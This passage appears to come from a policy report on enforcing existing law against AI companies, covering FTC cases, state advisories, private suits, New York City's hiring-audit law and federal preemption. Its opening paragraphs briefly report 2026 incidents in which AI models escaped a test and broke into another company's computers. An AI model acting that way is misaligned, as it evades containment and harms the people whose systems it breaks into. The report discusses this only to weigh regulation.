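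The events of 2026 have weakened one part of the critics' case. Gebru's phrase "faulty, unreliable systems" used to suggest that the models were too incompetent to be dangerous. That stopped being believable when models found their own way out of a test and into another company's computers. The phrase is still fair, because the models did something their makers didn't want. MacCarthy and Beier cite a report that companies are investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which their AI experiments went wrong.

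The incidents don't prove Hubinger's number either. The models were trying to pass a test, and the break-in doesn't show that they could have resisted a determined effort to shut them down. Estimates like 10% are personal judgments about an event that has never happened. Bedoya's suspicion about motives is reasonable when applied to chief executives who want an antitrust exemption, but it fits Jacob Coxon less well, because he gave up his job at Anthropic before issuing his warning.

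Much of the legal argument holds whether or not AI ever threatens anyone's life. A vendor that lies about its error rate still commits deception, and a tenant-screening tool can still discriminate. Hugging Face's possible negligence claim depends on what happened to its computers.

Other parts depend on the size of the risk, but less on the risk of extinction than the public debate suggests. In Shavell's model, liability begins to fail once the possible harm exceeds what a company can pay, which could happen in an attack on a power grid. A 0.1% chance of $1 trillion in damage has an expected cost of $1 billion, the same as in the example above, so someone who thinks Hubinger's estimate is a hundred times too high could still want safety rules. The estimate matters more for how strict those rules should be. A duty to contain and monitor dangerous tests is cheap enough to justify even if the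 odds of harm are very low, but a government power to forbid training a model needs much stronger evidence.

If Gebru is right that the danger is overblown, companies can pay for most of the harm they cause, and enforcing existing law could achieve a lot. Teachout takes the companies' warnings seriously, so she relies on liability where it is weakest. Most of the protection would have to come from the additional safety laws she asks for.

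## Who enforces the law, and whether they do

In her September post, Khan assumed that officials have the powers they need and are failing to use them. She ran the FTC from June 2021 until January 2025, so one way to test that claim is to compare how she and her successor have used section 5.

### The FTC under Khan and under Ferguson

Khan's best-known AI cases came in her last thirteen months, from Rite Aid in December 2023 to IntelliVision a year later. Most were about false advertising. The main exception was Rite Aid, which concerned what a system did to shoppers. Khan was eager to use existing law against the largest developers, and the agency began investigating OpenAI in July 2023, but it had filed no case by the time she left.

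Andrew Ferguson, who replaced her, also holds a version of the no-exemption position. In Inside Privacy's *FTC Challenges Deceptive Artificial Intelligence Claims*, he wants the agency to enforce existing law when illegal conduct involves AI "no differently than when it does not". AI cases have continued under him. DiResta (2026), in *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation*, describes several:

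- Workado sold a tool for detecting AI-written text, which it advertised as 98% accurate. The FTC alleged that the tool was built mainly for academic writing and was right only 53% of the time on ordinary text.
- Air AI sold business opportunities to entrepreneurs and small firms with promises about earnings and refunds. The proposed order includes an $18 million judgment.
- FBA Machine, which Khan's FTC had sued, accepted a $15.7 million judgment, though the FTC suspended part of it because the defendants could not pay.
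- Three companies advertised an "Active Listening" service that would target ads using conversations picked up by people's phones. According to the FTC, the service never listened to anyone and consisted of marked-up email lists. The companies agreed to pay $930,000 between them.

All four cases are about what companies told their customers. The FTC still pursues companies that lie about AI but has cut back on cases about what AI products can do, which DiResta, a lawyer at Holland & Knight, calls a "dual approach". The reversal of the Rytr order fits that description. A case like Rite Aid's, in which the system harmed people regardless of what the company had said about it, now seems less likely.

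The FTC also has less money and fewer staff. Its appropriation fell by about 10%, from $425.7 million in 2025 to $383.6 million in 2026. By the agency's count, its staff grew from 1,123 in 2021 to 1,292 in 2024, then fell to 1,225 in 2025. Congress approved only 1,100 staff for 2026, according to Epstein Becker Green's *FTC Submits Budget Request for FY 2027*.

The FTC's *Fiscal Year 2026 Congressional Budget Justification*, which Ferguson signed, had requested this cut in exactly those amounts, including a reduction in consumer-protection staff from 583 to 551. A year later he asked for $426.7 million, slightly more than the agency had received before the cut. He told MLex (2026) that the agency needed the money for expensive lawsuits and for hiring economists, lawyers and paralegals. The consumer-protection staff also handle robocalls, funeral homes and every other kind of business the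 FTC covers, so they can spend only part of their time on AI.

### The companion chatbot inquiry

The FTC opened its inquiry into companion chatbots in September 2025, almost eight months after Khan left, though some press coverage credits her with it. Ortutay (2025) reported the inquiry for the Associated Press in *FTC launches inquiry into the great teenage chatbot companion problem*. The FTC wanted to know how companies evaluate the safety of these chatbots, limit their effects on children and warn parents. In announcing the inquiry, Ferguson called protecting children online "a top priority for the Trump-Vance FTC".

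The inquiry is a study under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets the agency demand information without accusing anyone of breaking the law. Lennett reports in *FTC Opens Inquiry into AI Chatbots and Their Impact on Children* that the FTC gave no date for finishing it. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) warned that such studies often take years to produce a public report, though Khan's 6(b) study of partnerships between AI developers and cloud companies took about twelve months. But Character.AI, one of the seven businesses that received the 2025 orders, was in bankruptcy by October 2026.

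The investigation that the FTC confirmed in September 2026 is more serious because it could lead to charges. The agency opened it over the summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026). By October 15 it had sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Washenko's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* (2026). Ferguson has therefore taken at least one step that the critics wanted against the largest developers. Khan's investigation of OpenAI is a reason not to assume that Ferguson will file a case.

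### What the states have said and done

State attorneys general can act without the FTC's permission. Four states have published especially detailed statements about how their existing laws apply to AI.

Massachusetts issued the first state advisory on how existing law applies to AI, in April 2024. Its attorney general warned that a company may break the state's consumer-protection law by selling an AI system that doesn't work as advertised, or by calling a service fully automated when people do some of the work. The advisory also covers voice cloning used to trick people and discrimination by algorithms, including disparate impact.

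California published two advisories in January 2025. In the general one, it warned that a business may be liable for supplying an AI product if it knows, or should know, that customers will use it to break the law. In the other, on health care, it said that an insurer may be breaking the law if it uses AI to deny claims in a way that overrides doctors' views about treatment.

New Jersey's guidance, from the same month, covers only discrimination. It says an employer or landlord can be liable for a biased tool even if another company built it and nobody intended the bias. That removes the excuse Reed's landlord would most likely offer. In December 2025 the state also adopted regulations on disparate impact, just as federal agencies were repealing theirs.

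Connecticut's February 2026 memorandum covers civil rights, privacy, consumer protection and antitrust law. Buchalter reads it as a guide to the complaints the state might file. For example, a company that ignores a customer's request to delete personal data could face a privacy case whether or not it used the data to train a model.

These documents are legal opinions by the officials who would bring the cases. Like the federal agencies' 2023 joint statement, they create no duties, and judges can disagree with them. They also cite new laws alongside old ones. Connecticut's privacy act dates from 2022, and California's general advisory lists several AI statutes that had just taken effect. "Existing law" in these states is therefore broader than it was a decade ago.

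The advisories have led to some enforcement. Fifteen months after Massachusetts warned companies about disparate impact, its attorney general settled with the student lender Earnest. All four states have also brought antitrust suits against RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, though California and Connecticut sued before they published their advisories.

Excluding cases over pricing software, the report has so far described at least twelve state actions under general law since September 2024. Texas settled with Pieces, Massachusetts settled with Earnest, Pennsylvania acted against Character.AI, and nine states have sued OpenAI. The two settlements brought in $2.5 million. The suits against OpenAI all date from June 2026 or later, so they are too recent to have produced a judgment. Twelve actions is few for an industry with more than a billion users, but the number rose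 sharply in 2026. PYMNTS's *State AGs Put Businesses on Notice* (2026) warns companies that existing laws may be a more immediate risk than new AI statutes.

States can also seek civil penalties for a first offense, which the FTC usually cannot. California's unfair competition law allows a penalty of up to $2,500 per violation, and courts often count violations by the number of victims. A company that misled 100,000 Californians could in theory owe $250 million, although a judge would probably order much less.

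The size of a penalty matters less once a company runs out of money. In October 2026, a bipartisan group of 40 attorneys general asked the court handling Character.AI's bankruptcy to protect children and consumers in any sale of the business or its assets (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Ellison asks court to protect children and consumers*, 2026). A buyer might otherwise get teenagers' private conversations along with the software. Bankruptcy normally freezes private lawsuits against a company but lets governments continue cases that protect the public. Governments still have to wait with other creditors for any money.

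### Where people can sue for themselves

Private lawsuits matter most when officials lose interest. Mobley's case against Workday has continued even though the EEOC stopped pursuing claims based only on disparate impact. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI eleven months before the FTC began its study, and the company settled with her in the study's early months.

But whether an injured person can sue depends on the statute, and several of the newest laws don't allow it:

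| Law | Government enforcer | Can an injured person sue under it? |
|---|---|---|
| Section 5 of the FTC Act | FTC | No |
| Title VII (jobs) | EEOC | Yes, after filing a charge |
| Most state consumer-protection statutes | State attorney general | Usually, but often only after losing money or property |
| New York City's hiring-audit law | A city agency | No |
| Colorado's 2026 act | State attorney general | No |
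| California's SB 53 | State attorney general | No, except for whistleblowers |
| California's SB 243 (companion chatbots) | None named | Yes |

The requirement to have lost money is an obstacle in chatbot cases. California voters added it to the state's unfair competition law in 2004 to stop lawyers from suing small businesses on behalf of people who had lost nothing. A teenager whom a free chatbot encourages to self-harm may have lost no money. The family could still sue for negligence or product liability, though those claims have their own difficulties.

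SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires companies that run companion chatbots to have a plan for responding to users who mention suicide, and to remind children regularly that they are talking to software. Anyone injured by a violation can claim their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees. Mills (2026), in *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules*, points out that people can use this right without waiting for a regulator. In this respect, a statute written for AI is more useful to victims than the general law it supplements.

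Business groups object that fixed damages reward lawyers for finding technical violations. They have a good example in Illinois, where the state's highest court ruled in 2023 that a company violates the face and fingerprint privacy law every time it scans someone without proper consent. The restaurant chain White Castle, which had workers scan their fingers to see their pay stubs, estimated that it could owe $17 billion. Legislators fixed the problem the following year by allowing only one recovery per person. They kept the right to sue, so the example supports careful drafting more than it supports leaving enforcement to officials.

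### New York City's hiring-audit law

A statute written for AI could also be easier to enforce than general law, because it can specify exactly what officials should check. New York City's Local Law 144 has been a test of this since July 2023. An employer that uses an automated tool to make or substantially assist hiring and promotion decisions must get an independent audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates. The audit compares how often the tool favors people of each race and sex. The law doesn't require any particular result, so an employer whose audit shows large disparities can publish it and keep using the tool, though someone could still sue under discrimination law.

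For Wright and colleagues' *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker would. They found audits from 18 employers (about 5%) and notices from 13 (about 3%).

Nobody outside the companies can tell whether these figures reflect mass disobedience. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a human's. An employer that says it weighs the score equally with an interview has no duties under the law, so two employers could use the same software and only one would need an audit. Wright and colleagues coined the term "null compliance" for cases where a missing audit might mean either that an employer is breaking the law or that the law doesn't cover it.

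Nearly all the audits the researchers found reported ratios above four-fifths. Employers with worse results had good reason not to publish them, because the city's fine is at most $1,500 per violation per day, while a published audit could help rejected applicants bring a much more expensive discrimination suit.

A larger study, *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), found other reasons to distrust the reassuring numbers. The team spent hundreds of hours collecting 116 audits, which covered only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. The city kept no central collection, and some employers replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address. Many applicants had not stated their race or sex, and the audit results could be quite different depending on the race and sex of those applicants.

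Suppose a tool selects 50% of white applicants and 45 of the 100 applicants known to be Black. The ratio of the two selection rates is 0.90, which passes the four-fifths test. If another 50 applicants who left the race question blank were also Black, and the tool selected only 10 of them, the true rate for Black applicants would be 55 out of 150, or about 37%. The ratio would then be 0.73, which fails.

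Enforcement was poor as well. The city's consumer and worker protection agency relied on complaints, and job seekers rarely know enough to complain. In December 2025 the state comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the agency's enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarizes the findings. When auditors called the city's hotline about hiring tools, 75% of their calls never reached the agency. The agency had noticed one problem in its review of 32 companies' published audits, while the auditors found at least 17 in the same documents. The agency also hadn't consulted the city's technology office. It has since agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, including better training and demonstrations of the tools.

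An AI-specific statute can therefore go unenforced as easily as a general one. Local Law 144 is weaker than Title VII in one way, because Title VII covers a hiring practice no matter how much weight the employer gives the score. Colorado has repeated part of this mistake. Its new duties apply only when a tool's output "materially influences" a decision, and landlords and employers will argue about what that means. But the New York law gave the public 116 audits that Title VII would not have produced. Most of its faults also have obvious fixes, such as a public register and a rule that covers every tool used to score candidates.

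### The executive order and the FTC's policy statement

States can enforce their laws only as long as federal law allows it. Congress can override (preempt) state law by statute. A court can also infer preemption when nobody could obey both the state and federal law, or when the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve.

President Trump's executive order of December 11, 2025 directed the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states with laws the administration considers onerous, and called for a proposal to Congress, which became the White House framework of 2026. The order remains in force. On April 24, 2026, the Justice Department joined a federal lawsuit over Colorado's original AI Act, according to PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law*.

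The order also gave the FTC chairman until March 11 to explain when section 5 overrides state laws that require changes to the "truthful outputs" of AI models, a phrase quoted in Tech Policy Press' *The FTC's AI Preemption Authority is Limited*. The FTC published a proposed statement in July, after a 2–0 vote, and took comments until July 31. In mid-October Everything-PR, a trade site, still described it as proposed.

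The FTC reasons that people expect a chatbot to aim for accuracy, so a company deceives them if it secretly adjusts the answers to serve an ideological purpose. A state can't require a company to do what section 5 forbids. The FTC said Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act "appears to coerce companies into altering the output" of their models. Tech Policy Press' *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* notes that the state had already repealed that law, which required measures against discrimination and did not expressly require anyone to add bias.

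A larger problem with the theory is that a company could follow a state's rule and still comply with section 5 by telling its users. DiResta explains that, under the proposed statement, a company can avoid deceiving people by clearly disclosing that its system has other priorities. The International Center for Law & Economics, which usually opposes AI-specific rules, told the FTC it knew of no state AI law that makes it impossible to obey section 5 as well. TechFreedom's *Letter re Deceptive AI Policy Statement Public Comments* (2026) adds that section 5 "by its terms, preempts no state law".

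IAPP's *A view from DC* observes that a policy statement isn't binding and cannot give section 5 a preemptive effect that the statute lacks. Companies and the Justice Department could cite it in court, but judges would be free to ignore it. Khan had argued that section 5 was broad enough for officials to act without new AI laws. Oddly, her successor is now using that breadth to argue that states may not have such laws.

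### Would a chatbot suit survive a federal override?

Congress could settle the matter by barring states from regulating AI. Most serious proposals would leave "generally applicable" laws in force, because a ban that covered them could stop a state from prosecuting investment fraud just because a chatbot wrote the sales pitch. Such a ban would create a literal AI exemption, and defendants of every kind would claim that their software was AI.

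The exemption for general laws can be weaker than it sounds. In 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws that spared general laws if they treated AI like comparable technology. A Senate compromise would have protected laws on deceptive practices and children's safety, but only if they placed no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Opponents saw that a company could call almost any costly lawsuit an undue burden. The Senate removed the whole moratorium on July 1, 2025, by 99 votes to 1.

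Older cases show that whether federal law blocks a general state law depends heavily on the federal statute's wording. Federal law limits what states can require of cigarette advertising, but in *Altria v. Good* (2008) the Supreme Court let smokers sue over "light" cigarettes under Maine's deceptive-practices law because the duty not to deceive applies to everyone. In *Morales v. Trans World Airlines* (1992), the Court stopped states from using similar laws against misleading fare advertisements because Congress had preempted any state law "relating to" airline fares, which included general laws. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Court blocked a patient's claims over a federally approved medical device, holding that even an ordinary negligence suit can impose a state "requirement".

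Suppose a state sues a chatbot company for lying about its safety tests and for designing a product that is unfair to children. The claim about lying would almost certainly survive under an exemption for general law, for the reason given in *Altria*. The design claim is less secure. If the state asks a court to order age checks or shorter conversations, the company will say that the state is regulating AI under another name. A plain exemption should defeat that argument, but one with an "undue burden" condition might not. A family's claim under SB 243 would be most at risk. California wrote that law for chatbots, so the claim would need a separate exemption for child safety.

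Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, reported in September that members had introduced dozens of AI bills. None of the main proposals to override state AI laws had passed by early December, and any bill still pending when this Congress ends in January will have to start again. Their effects on a chatbot suit would differ:

- **The Obernolte–Trahan draft in the House (June 2026).** Its three-year ban would cover state laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. A suit over how a chatbot treats its users should survive. Iowa's complaint about OpenAI's testing of agents is closer to the line, though Iowa could reply that its consumer law doesn't target AI development or anything else in particular.
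- **The Senate negotiators' draft (September 2026).** If Congress let people sue over the federal duty of care that Stan describes, some victims might end up better off. If only a federal agency could enforce it, they would depend on an agency like the FTC.
- **Anthropic's draft (October 2026).** Politico published this confidential bill after the company had circulated it in Congress. It would override some state laws. The Next Web reported, in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, that Anthropic called that part of the wording "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. The new wording could decide whether state suits like those against OpenAI can go ahead.
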